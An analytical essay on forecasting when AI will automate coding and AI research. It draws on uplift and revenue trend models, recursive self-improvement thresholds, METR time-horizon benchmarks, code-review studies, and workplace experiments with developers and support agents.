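In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a version of its model that starts from coding uplift and gave it more weight than the version based on time horizons. The group thinks the amount of uplift an automated coder (AC) would provide is much clearer than the length of its time horizon.

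The simplest form of the method is short enough to do by hand. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the part that grows is uplift minus 1. If that part doubles at a steady rate, going from today's uplift u to the required uplift U takes

log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)) doublings.

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, AC would arrive in about May 2028.

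His lower bound for present uplift is 1.04, which he takes from an experiment by METR. Uplift minus 1 would then have to rise from 0.04 to 19, which takes 8.9 doublings, or 44 months, so AC would arrive in spring 2030. Even a very large disagreement about how much AI helps programmers today therefore changes the date by less than two years.

The uplift required for AC matters even less. Using the full model's median of 32 instead of 20 adds less than four months. The doubling time matters a lot, because the time until AC is proportional to it. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, after a correction for one unusually good model. Kokotajlo lengthened it to 5 months, partly because other researchers had the impression that progress was slower. AC would be 15 months away with a doubling time of 3.5 months, and three and a half years away with a doubling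 time of 10 months.

Steady doubling is a strong assumption, because it requires AI to keep working through the remaining tasks at a regular rate even though the easy ones go first. By Amdahl's law, an uplift of 2 means that at most half of coding work still goes at its old pace, and an uplift of 20 means that at most a twentieth does. If that last twentieth is mostly settling vague requirements with colleagues, or knowing why someone wrote old code in an unusual way, the doublings may slow down just before AC.

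One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that no speed-up, however large, shows that AI can work without people. A tool that makes a programmer 20 times faster may still produce nothing without the programmer. The objection is right about the simple calculation, but the full model partly addresses it by tracking the share of coding tasks that AI can do. That share follows a curve with a ceiling slightly above 100%, so AI can do every task at some finite level of ability. The group chose that ceiling because it thinks AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. This seems reasonable in the long run, but how soon the curve reaches 100% depends on another judgement, about how task difficulty is distributed.

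### Extending the trend in revenue

The AI Futures Project's other new version relates the leading AI developer's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index, which has recently risen by about 15 points a year. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow, and their median estimates of the current rate are between fivefold and sevenfold a year. They then guess how much revenue a company would have when it first achieved AC.

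A tenfold error in that guess would move the predicted date of AC by about 15 months, assuming sixfold growth a year. The guess is hard to check because no company has sold anything comparable.

One advantage of revenue as a measure is that it partly reflects whether AI works in organisations with approval processes and unwritten knowledge, because customers generally keep paying only for AI that is useful to them. A product that did well on benchmarks but failed in offices would eventually earn less. But revenue also depends on prices, on how much of its computing power a company reserves for customers, and on how quickly cautious firms sign contracts. Like productivity figures, it therefore doesn't separate slow progress in capability from slow adoption.

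### Experiments and research taste

Faster coding speeds up AI research only as far as researchers can test what they have coded. Testing an idea usually means training a model, which takes chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs.

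The exponent α sets this limit in Kwa's first equation. His ranges imply a value between about 0.1 and 0.35. At 0.2, if computing power stays the same, automating 90% of research tasks multiplies the labour on each remaining task by 10 but research output by only 1.6. Automating 99% multiplies output by 2.5. Most of the acceleration in the model comes from having more chips as well as more automation. In the simulations where automation comes early, around 2030, each human or AI researcher has much less computing power than today.

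Kwa still lets labour and computing power substitute for each other without any absolute limit. In the AI Futures Model, they are slightly more complementary, so even infinite computing power with a fixed staff would not produce infinite progress. Nobody has good evidence on how complementary they are. Cunningham and colleagues report that the one attempt to estimate this from companies' data was inconclusive. They suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

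Better research taste can compensate for a shortage of chips, because a researcher who chooses better experiments learns more from the same number. The AI Futures Model includes the rate at which AI's taste improves and a multiplier for the difference in taste between a median researcher and a top one, which Kokotajlo and Lifland both now put at about 4. Lifland raised his estimates of both in August because of an evaluation by P-Zero Research. According to Halstead, the preliminary results showed that Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research-taste tasks whose answers can be checked.

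This is encouraging evidence for an early date, but it covers only checkable tasks. Much of the value of taste lies in choosing a line of work whose worth becomes clear only after a year and a lot of expensive computation. Kwa's model does not treat taste as a separate skill. Since August, the AI Futures Project's model has accounted for the time needed to train a new AI before a better algorithm has any effect, which makes very fast progress after AC less likely.

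### Whether the feedback sustains itself

In all of these models, AI speeds up its own development to some extent, either directly or by bringing in money to fund it. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong this effect would have to be for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps accelerating even if companies stop adding researchers and chips. Automating research isn't enough to produce it, because ideas may become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

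In their simplified calculation, the acceleration sustains itself if

r × k × e > 1.

The first factor, r, is the return to research, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so r is about 1. The second, k, is how much AI's capabilities rise as algorithms become more efficient. It is about 6.5, which corresponds to 15 ECI points for a tenfold gain in efficiency. The last, e, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point. The condition therefore holds if e is above 1/6.5, or about 15%.

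Cunningham and colleagues then estimate e from Anthropic's experience. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, the company's models gained 16 ECI points. The uplift was close to zero at the start, and engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out to 9% per point. At that rate, the feedback is a little over half as strong as it would need to be. The true figure is probably lower, since the engineers likely overestimated their gains and engineering is only part of research.

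The result depends heavily on r. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithms became three times as efficient each year, but they also list a 2026 estimate of ten times, which covers more of the training process. If that estimate is right and research effort still triples each year, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, so 9% is enough. Research effort may also be growing faster now, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI coders had risen a hundredfold in six months. The calculation is more useful as a list of what companies should measure than as evidence that acceleration is still some way off.

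METR's later estimate that Anthropic's progress had sped up 1.9 times doesn't show whether progress could sustain itself on AI's contribution alone either, because staff and chips were also growing over the same period.

Cunningham and colleagues also show how AI's uneven abilities could cut an acceleration short. Suppose the compute needed to train an AI is the sum of what two algorithms use, and AI can improve only one of them. As that algorithm comes to need less compute, the other accounts for nearly all of what remains, and the acceleration dies away. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making a trained model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model, so progress would come in spurts.

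The most important distinction for AGI is between narrow capabilities, which improve AI algorithms, and broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow capabilities have to feed back into research. AI could therefore keep getting better at making itself efficient while improving only slowly at running clinical trials, perhaps because data on them remained scarce. Narrow progress might still spill over into broad capabilities, for example if a narrow system discovered a way to learn quickly from little experience, but the equations don't specify how likely that is.

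### How the models treat the four obstacles

These models include the unequal difficulty of skills more explicitly than any other obstacle. The compute gap, Kwa's v and the AI Futures Model's distribution of coding tasks all represent how much harder the last tasks are than the first. But the models rank tasks in a single order, from easy to hard, and assume that AI advances through that order as effective compute grows. Only Cunningham and colleagues allow research ability to improve quickly while other abilities barely improve, and they don't estimate how large the difference will be.

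The models represent task structure explicitly only in part, through ρ. They have no input for delayed feedback or unclear goals, so a forecaster has to represent these as a wider gap or a slower curve. In the uplift version, the fitted trend already includes their present effect.

Organisational complexity appears in Davidson's one-year rule and, loosely, in ρ and in the movement of workers between tasks. The uplift trend reflects the friction inside AI companies, and the revenue trend reflects some of the friction at their customers. No model allows for the possibility that friction grows once AI is used to do a whole job instead of to help the person who has it.

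These models neglect unwritten knowledge more than any other factor. Davidson's model and *GATE* leave out data, and the AI Futures Model assumes that data improves in step with algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues include data as a possible bottleneck in their equations but not in their calculation. Someone who thinks that unwritten knowledge will delay AGI by ten years can't enter that delay directly and would have to raise the compute required for AGI instead.

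The AI Futures Project's methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, gave similar dates for AC, which might seem to make up for some of these omissions. Kokotajlo was struck by the agreement because he had guessed the inputs without working out what they implied, and it made him slightly more confident.

The agreement is some evidence for the date, because METR's tests, employees' opinions and customers' payments are unlikely to have the same measurement error. If the tasks in METR's tests were unlike real work, for instance, we would not expect the revenue trend to give the same date.

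The methods are otherwise far from independent. The same few people chose the inputs for all of them, including the horizon, uplift and revenue that AC requires, and each of these guesses probably reflects a general sense of how close AC is. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland looked at the simplified uplift results before setting his uplift inputs. All the methods also use the same projections of chips, staff and research progress, so an error in those projections would shift all their dates in the same direction.

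The methods also share a weakness on the four obstacles. Each extends a trend from a period in which AI has mostly been taking over the easier parts of the work. If the remaining parts depend more on unwritten knowledge or slow feedback than the earlier parts did, growth in horizons, uplift and revenue could all slow at about the same time, and the methods would continue to give similar forecasts until then.

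## What benchmark tests show

If unclear goals and missing information will hold AI back, AI should already do worse on tasks that have them. But a forecast depends more on whether AI also improves more slowly on those tasks.

A benchmark can exaggerate AI's abilities a good deal and still give roughly the right date, provided it exaggerates by the same factor every year. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, illustrates this with OpenAI's o1 model. Its 50% horizon was 39 minutes, eight doublings short of a working month of 167 hours. At 218 days per doubling, AI would reach a one-month horizon in 4.8 years. If the true horizon on real work were half as long, reaching one month would take one more doubling, or 0.6 years. If each doubling took twice as long, it would take another 4.8 years.

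### How METR measures time horizon

METR started with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password. One that takes about an hour involves writing a script to convert data between two formats and working out the rules from examples. The longest take up to 30 hours. A program scores every attempt.

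To find out how long the tasks take, METR timed skilled people doing them, in more than 800 attempts that lasted 2,529 hours altogether. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating the average. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that nobody had completed under test conditions. Each AI agent then attempted each task about eight times, and METR fitted a curve to the results:

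p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and h is its 50% horizon. The exponent β determines how steeply p falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, and an AI with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a task that takes a person two hours in much less time. METR also tries to leave out tasks that are long only because they contain many short ones. It counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. This partly answers the objection that AI's long tasks are easy to split into short ones, though a large project may split in less obvious ways.

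The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025, doubling every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-estimates the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

The estimate for a single model is less stable. GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes when METR changed the tasks and the software that runs them. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

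The newest time horizons are about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

To locate a 50% horizon, METR needs many tasks that the AI fails about half the time. Most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). If an AI completes nearly all of those, its horizon must be longer, but the estimate then depends on a few long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. One or two extra successes can change the estimate by hours. The human times are also least certain for long tasks. People often failed more than half of their attempts at these, and METR counts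 only successful attempts, which probably makes the tasks look shorter than they are. Kwa and colleagues thought this might make them underestimate AI's progress.

Longer tasks would improve METR's benchmark, and the critique *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* proposes tasks of 16 hours to five days. These are expensive because METR would have to pay several people for up to a week of work on each one. Success on a realistic long task is also often too complicated for a program to check. If METR keeps only the long tasks that a program can check, the benchmark may become less like real work as time horizons grow.

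Another objection in the same critique is that METR doesn't test Claude Code or Codex, the coding tools many engineers use to work with AI. METR now lists both among the tools it chooses from for its evaluations. AI models often perform much better with good tools, so some of the measured progress may come from the tools rather than the models.

### Whether messy tasks improve more slowly

METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. None requires the AI to cooperate or compete with another agent, few penalize a single mistake, and usually nothing changes unless the AI changes it. To find out how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 properties that make real tasks messy, including limited resources, mistakes that can't be undone, a changing environment, unclear scoring and the need to look for information. Two contractors and a researcher then checked each task for these properties,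 and its messiness score was the number it had.

The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

AI did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length predicted. Each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. But AI improved just as quickly on messy tasks. On tasks of less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and less messy groups. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks.

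On this evidence, messiness lowers AI's performance without slowing its improvement. A rough calculation suggests how long a delay this could cause. If one extra point of messiness lowers the success rate from 50% to 42%, it multiplies the odds of success by about 0.72. Suppose a research paper scores 11 for messiness, about eight points above the average task, and each point has the same effect on the odds. If the odds of success are four times better on a task a quarter as long, as for the model that Ho examined, the time horizon for writing papers would be about 14 times shorter than the usual one. That gap is just under four doublings, or about 11 months at METR's recent rate and just over two years at the older one. Jurkovic's estimates from the same ratings, lags of 15 and 7 months, are of a similar size.

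The calculation extends the pattern beyond anything METR tested, and a task with 11 messy properties may be harder than their separate effects suggest. But the scores may exaggerate how much messiness holds back later models, because Kwa and colleagues chose properties that they expected to trouble the models of the time.

Making a task messier for people may not make it harder for an AI. In one task, people and AI had to find a fact in a folder of reports. When METR gave the files meaningless names and stopped specifying which report to look in, people took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the tidy version, o1 had often searched for the exact phrase "AR report", failed to find it because the phrase in the file was "ARA report", and guessed. It searched more widely in the messy version, where it wasn't given the report's name.

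Agents had more consistent trouble with missing information. METR's staff read 32 of o1's failed attempts and found that it gave up too early in half of them, often by submitting an answer before looking at everything it needed. Agents typically guessed how software worked and read the documentation only after an error, even when the task told them where to find it. This approach doesn't work when an agent must first find out who has the information it needs. Still, such habits can change quickly. GPT-4, an earlier model, repeated an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failed attempts, while o1 did so in only 2 of 32.

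METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon method beyond software to work such as using a computer and driving a car. METR found similar exponential trends across these domains but at very different levels, which again suggests that some skills are harder for AI than others. Much of the data was less reliable than the software data, so the tests could easily have missed a skill that improves somewhat more slowly.

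### Code that passes the tests

Automatic scoring can check only what somebody thought to test. In August 2025, METR studied what this misses by giving 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports that the AI's code passed tests written by the projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's staff then reviewed some of the submissions by hand, and none was good enough to merge as it stood.

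The exact rates mean little with so few tasks. A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 submissions by five AI models from mid-2024 to late 2025, covering 95 of the problems. The maintainers weren't told whether each submission came from a person or an AI.

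METR also gave the maintainers 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided the AI's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that 34% counted as 50%. After this adjustment, the rate was still about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score on average. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code that passed the tests.

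Some of the rejected code didn't solve the problem or broke something else. But among the newer Claude models, the remaining faults were increasingly ones of quality, such as wordy code or code that didn't follow the project's standards. Bakal's agents similarly kept breaking unwritten conventions.

The models in METR's study had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults, and it doesn't claim that AI is incapable of writing acceptable code. Because the study measures what AI produces without help, it overstates the obstacle for a firm whose engineers review AI's work anyway. The lack of help matters more for an automated coder (AC), though other AI agents could review its code.

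Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that tests taken from open-source projects often check for one particular solution and reject others that work. OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. METR's maintainers found such an error in only 1 of 27 problems, but OpenAI had deliberately looked where errors were likely. Some coding tasks that seem very hard may therefore just have faulty tests.

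The maintainers' decisions are weaker evidence about the trend than the messiness scores are. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, with a standard error of 5.5, so chance could explain the difference. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For one of the three projects, acceptance rates rose faster than benchmark scores. The main estimate therefore gives only weak support to the expectation that quality will improve more slowly than test results.

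The size of the change may also matter. The human solutions changed about 17 lines on average in the larger study and more than 500 in the study where METR found nothing it could merge. The studies used different models and reviewers, so the comparison is imperfect, but a large change would plausibly involve more of the conventions that a newcomer doesn't know.

Kwa and colleagues saw how much such knowledge matters when they tested AI models on problems from METR's own software. One task was to add simple comments to ten files. It took a maintainer five minutes and an outside contractor 93, and none of the AI models did it properly. The contractors often didn't know the project's tools, while the AI models knew the tools but struggled with how the whole project fitted together. The test used only a few problems and models from 2024, but the result is close to what the argument about tacit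 knowledge predicts, since general expertise was not what was missing.

METR advises people to think of its two-hour tasks as work that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Kwa and colleagues suggest that an AI with a one-month horizon could learn a project on its own, because new employees take about a month to become useful. That is possible, but a long horizon on self-contained tasks doesn't show that an AI can learn a workplace from its colleagues.

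### Where the failures fall

The gap between 50% and 80% horizons gives a further clue about the tasks AI fails. Suppose an AI were equally likely to make a fatal mistake at every moment of a task. Its chance of finishing would then halve with each additional stretch of length h:

p = 0.5^(t/h)

For 80% success, t/h must be log 0.8 / log 0.5, or 0.32. The 80% horizon would be 32% of the 50% horizon.

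METR originally measured a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about 9% as long. The table compares the two patterns. The right-hand column uses METR's formula with β set to 0.58, the value that fits both measurements.

| Time the task takes a person | Success if mistakes were equally likely at every moment | Success on a curve through METR's two values |
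|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99% | 91% |
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 1 hour 33 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 33% |

Claude Opus 4.5 failed more short tasks and completed more long ones than it would have if every minute of task length carried the same chance of failure. The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how well they suit AI. METR's results for GPT-5 fit this explanation. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

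This supports the idea that abilities are uneven, even within software. Many failures seem to come from particular tasks that AI can't yet do, so making fewer careless slips may not be enough to make it reliable. However, a 33% chance of finishing a 16-hour task is better than someone worried about accumulating errors would expect.

The ratio can't show why the failed tasks are difficult. They might involve hidden information, an unfamiliar tool or a faulty test. It also doesn't show that an AI becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. If mistakes were equally likely at every moment of each task, but much more common on some tasks than others, the combined results would look much the same. The exact figure of 9% may also be inaccurate, because METR derived both horizons from a single fitted curve, and the mistake it corrected in March concerned a setting that affects how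 steep such curves are.

Going from 27 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes takes 3.4 doublings, or about 10 months at the recent rate and two years at the older one. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons had doubled every 204 days and 50% horizons every 207 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons for the models in that paper, but nearly 11 times shorter for Claude Opus 4.5. One model isn't enough to establish that the gap is widening, but if it keeps widening, forecasts based on 50% horizons will be increasingly early for work that needs reliability.

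### Tests of organisational work

Nobody has a comparable series for organisational difficulty, partly because benchmarks rarely include it. Barres and colleagues collected 522 prominent benchmarks from two public indices, recognised conference papers and AI companies' reports on their models. They found that only 118 of these (23%) are described as including at least one of their six organisational conditions, and about half of those include only one. The share has grown from 1 of the 49 benchmarks published before 2023 to 42 of the 129 published in 2026 up to October, though part of the increase reflects a change in which benchmarks the indices track.

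A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, labeled the benchmarks using the papers that describe them, and had to support each label with a quotation. When Barres and colleagues repeated the procedure for 40 benchmarks, the model gave the same answer for 94% of the labels. The labeling was therefore consistent, but the model could have made the same mistakes both times. It may also have missed conditions that a benchmark's paper doesn't describe.

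Only 2 of the 522 benchmarks involve tacit knowledge, and only 4 require the agent to use information that colleagues have. None includes a situation where someone other than the official decision-maker actually decides. Even GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, two well-known tests built on professional work, include none of the six conditions, because the agent works alone and gets its materials at the start. High scores on them would be little evidence of whether AI could sort out the service dates after a merger.

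Less prominent benchmarks cover more conditions. Barres and colleagues also examined 523 conference papers on benchmarks that looked organisational or used games, and 77% of these papers claimed to cover at least one condition. But many of the other actors in these benchmarks are players in games, who are poor substitutes for colleagues at work.

*TheAgentCompany* (2024) comes closer by putting an AI to work in a simulated software company, where it can message colleagues. In one task, a colleague asks for more equipment than the budget allows, and the agent has to negotiate a smaller request. The AI models scored poorly on tasks that required the company's chat system, and the paper concluded that they still lacked communication skills. A more recent test of computer use, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), includes a simulated manager who announces spending limits and exceptions.

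The customer-service benchmark *τ²-bench* (Barres et al., 2025) measures more directly how much an agent's performance suffers when it depends on someone else. In one version the agent carries out every step itself, and in the other it has to guide a simulated customer through some of them. The success rate dropped by 18% for GPT-4.1 and by 25% for o4-mini when the customer was involved. The underlying problem stayed much the same, so most of the drop probably comes from having to work through the customer.

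These results are for models from 2024 and early 2025, and they don't show how performance is changing over time. The simulated colleagues and customers are also language models, and researchers disagree about how well they imitate people. The simulated people may be more patient than a busy administrator, or more confusing.

Barres and colleagues recommend more tests like *τ²-bench*, which keep the technical task constant and change only the organisational conditions. Researchers could run several generations of AI on both versions to see whether the gap is closing.

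## What experiments with people at work show

Real workplaces have many obstacles that benchmarks mostly leave out, such as undocumented code, busy colleagues and vague requests. Researchers can learn about these obstacles by giving AI to only some workers, or by allowing it on only some tasks. In the best of these studies, researchers pick at random who gets AI, because workers who choose to use it might be keener or more skilled than those who don't.

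### Experts working on their own code

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. The 16 participants were developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. They listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. When AI was available, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

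The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed AI had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a cut of nearly 40%.

The slowdown is surprising because the developers were free to ignore the AI, but they didn't notice it was slowing them down. Screen recordings show that they spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster.

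The developers thought they were working about 1.25 times as fast as usual, but their actual speed was 0.84 times normal, so they overestimated it by a factor of 1.5. Estimates of coding uplift that rely on surveys of employees may be too high for the same reason. If engineers who report a fourfold gain overestimate by the same factor, their true gain is about 2.7 times.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was that the AI lacked undocumented knowledge of the code. One developer said the AI behaved like a new contributor and made edits in the wrong places. Another knew that a line had to stay because of an odd case involving older data, but found this very hard to convey to the AI.

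The trial can't show how much of the 19% slowdown came from missing knowledge of this kind. The evidence comes from the developers' own accounts, and they had misjudged how AI affected their speed. The projects were also very large, averaging over a million lines of code, and the AI made many mistakes unrelated to hidden knowledge. The slowdown seemed worse on tasks where the developers considered themselves experts, but the trial was too small to establish this. Even if the pattern is real, the reason may be that experts have less time to save.

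Earlier experiments had found large gains on easier tasks. In one that Becker and colleagues cite, programmers with AI wrote a simple web server about twice as fast. The task came with visible tests, required no knowledge of an existing project, and resembled many examples in AI training data. The contrast with METR's trial fits the view that context matters more than task length, although the two experiments also used different people and tools.

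The AI also told some developers things they didn't know. One developer estimated that it saved three hours on a first attempt at using Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when code changes. It pointed another to a useful function in their own project. Although the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project, it could find this function in the files, where an expert had missed it.

### METR's second study

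The results of the first trial are now out of date. METR began a second study in August 2025, when many developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reports data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and the others came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR also cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

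| Developers | Start of study | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 in the first trial | February 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84 times |
| 10 who returned | August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 times |
| 47 new developers | August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 times |

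The AI Futures Project cites the last two results as an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the true effect was probably larger than the estimates. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so those who expected the most from it tended not to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the participants also said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it, and another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The lower pay probably made these problems worse.

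Leaving a few tasks out of a study can hide most of the benefit of AI. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 10% of the time, and one task that AI shortens from 20 hours to 2. AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 18.2, which makes the developer 2.1 times as fast. If the developer leaves the long task out of the study, the researchers see only a reduction from 18 hours to 16.2, which makes the developer appear 1.1 times as fast.

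The example is deliberately extreme. METR thinks selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. The figure of 2.1 could also exaggerate AI's value, since without AI a developer might never have done the 20-hour task. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, used values that favoured a high speed-up to see how much selection might matter, and arrived at a speed-up of about 20%. The author doesn't offer this as a best guess, and any such analysis has to start from the developers who took part.

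Developers who ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, also found it hard to say how long a task had taken them. METR therefore regards its data as only very weak evidence about how much the effect has grown.

Still, the results give some reason to doubt that unwritten knowledge keeps AI from helping experts. The returning developers presumably knew as much about their projects as before, yet the estimated effect of AI on their work changed from a slowdown in the first trial to a speed-up within a year. There were only ten of them, and they may have been unusually well disposed to AI. The results for the new developers also fit poorly with the explanation based on familiarity. Becker and colleagues had suggested that AI might help more on small, new projects. The second study included more of these, but the new developers' estimated gain was smaller than that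 of the returning ones. The intervals overlap too much to settle the question.

### How AI passed on the skills of the best workers

Customer support provides better evidence that AI can acquire tacit knowledge. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses by chat. Their employer, a large software company, introduced an AI assistant, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. The assistant used an early GPT model, so the size of the effect reflects the AI of that period.

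The assistant suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. It was trained on past chats labelled by outcome, such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took. The labels also identified chats from top performers.

Customer-support agents with an AI assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour than those without it. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before and the quality of their work fell slightly. New agents who had used the assistant for two months performed as well as agents who had worked for more than six months without it.

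Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared how agents' results changed after they got AI with how other agents' results changed over the same period. Managers decided when most agents got access, so this was not a randomised trial, but gains were similar among the 22 agents given AI in a small randomised pilot.

Good support agents know when to ask another question before settling on a diagnosis and how to calm an angry customer, but they may be unable to state a rule for either. The AI didn't need a rule because it could infer what worked from thousands of examples. After the rollout, less skilled agents began to write more like highly skilled ones. They also kept some of their improvement when the software broke down, so they had learned something from it.

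This evidence counts against the view that AI can't use knowledge nobody has written down, but such knowledge is unusually easy for AI to learn in support work. The company recorded the chats, could soon see whether a problem had been solved, and employed thousands of people to do nearly the same job. An AI learning to judge mergers would have none of these advantages.

It is also unclear how much of what the AI passed on was problem-solving skill. Most of the gain was in speed. The share of chats that ended in a solution rose by only 1.3 percentage points from 82%, which could be due to chance. But AI helped most with relatively rare problems, where an individual agent had little experience, which suggests it passed on some knowledge of solutions as well as a way of talking to customers.

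A randomised experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, raises the same doubt. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied support agents, some of whom had an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. The company figures in the paper date from 2023 and early 2024, so the assistant's model is probably old too. On average, agents with access worked faster and got better ratings, but customers came back with the same problem within three days about as often as before.

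The best fifth of agents got worse, with lower ratings and more customers coming back. They followed the AI's suggestions less than other agents did, so Ni and colleagues doubt that they trusted it too much. More likely, the assistant disrupted how they handled several chats at once, since using it made them stay away from each chat for longer. If so, AI that improved one part of the job interfered with their timing, one of the six organisational conditions.

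The quality of AI advice may also depend on skilled people continuing to work without it. In the earlier study, top agents followed the AI's suggestions more often over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that if these agents contribute fewer solutions of their own, later versions of the AI will have less to learn from when new problems appear.

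### Working with AI instead of a colleague

An experiment at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, comes closer to testing coordination. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) asked whether AI could provide some of the benefits of a human teammate. The version later published in a journal covers 791 professionals who took part in one-day online workshops between May and July 2024. They worked on real product problems from their own business units, either alone or in pairs, and with or without GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are now far behind the best models. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side.

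Expert evaluators rated the proposals without knowing how people had produced them. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher (about 6%), individuals with AI scored 0.37 higher (about 10%), and pairs with AI scored 0.39 higher. So one person with AI did about as well as two people without it, and giving a person with AI a colleague made little difference to the average score. However, pairs with AI were the most likely to produce a proposal in the top tenth.

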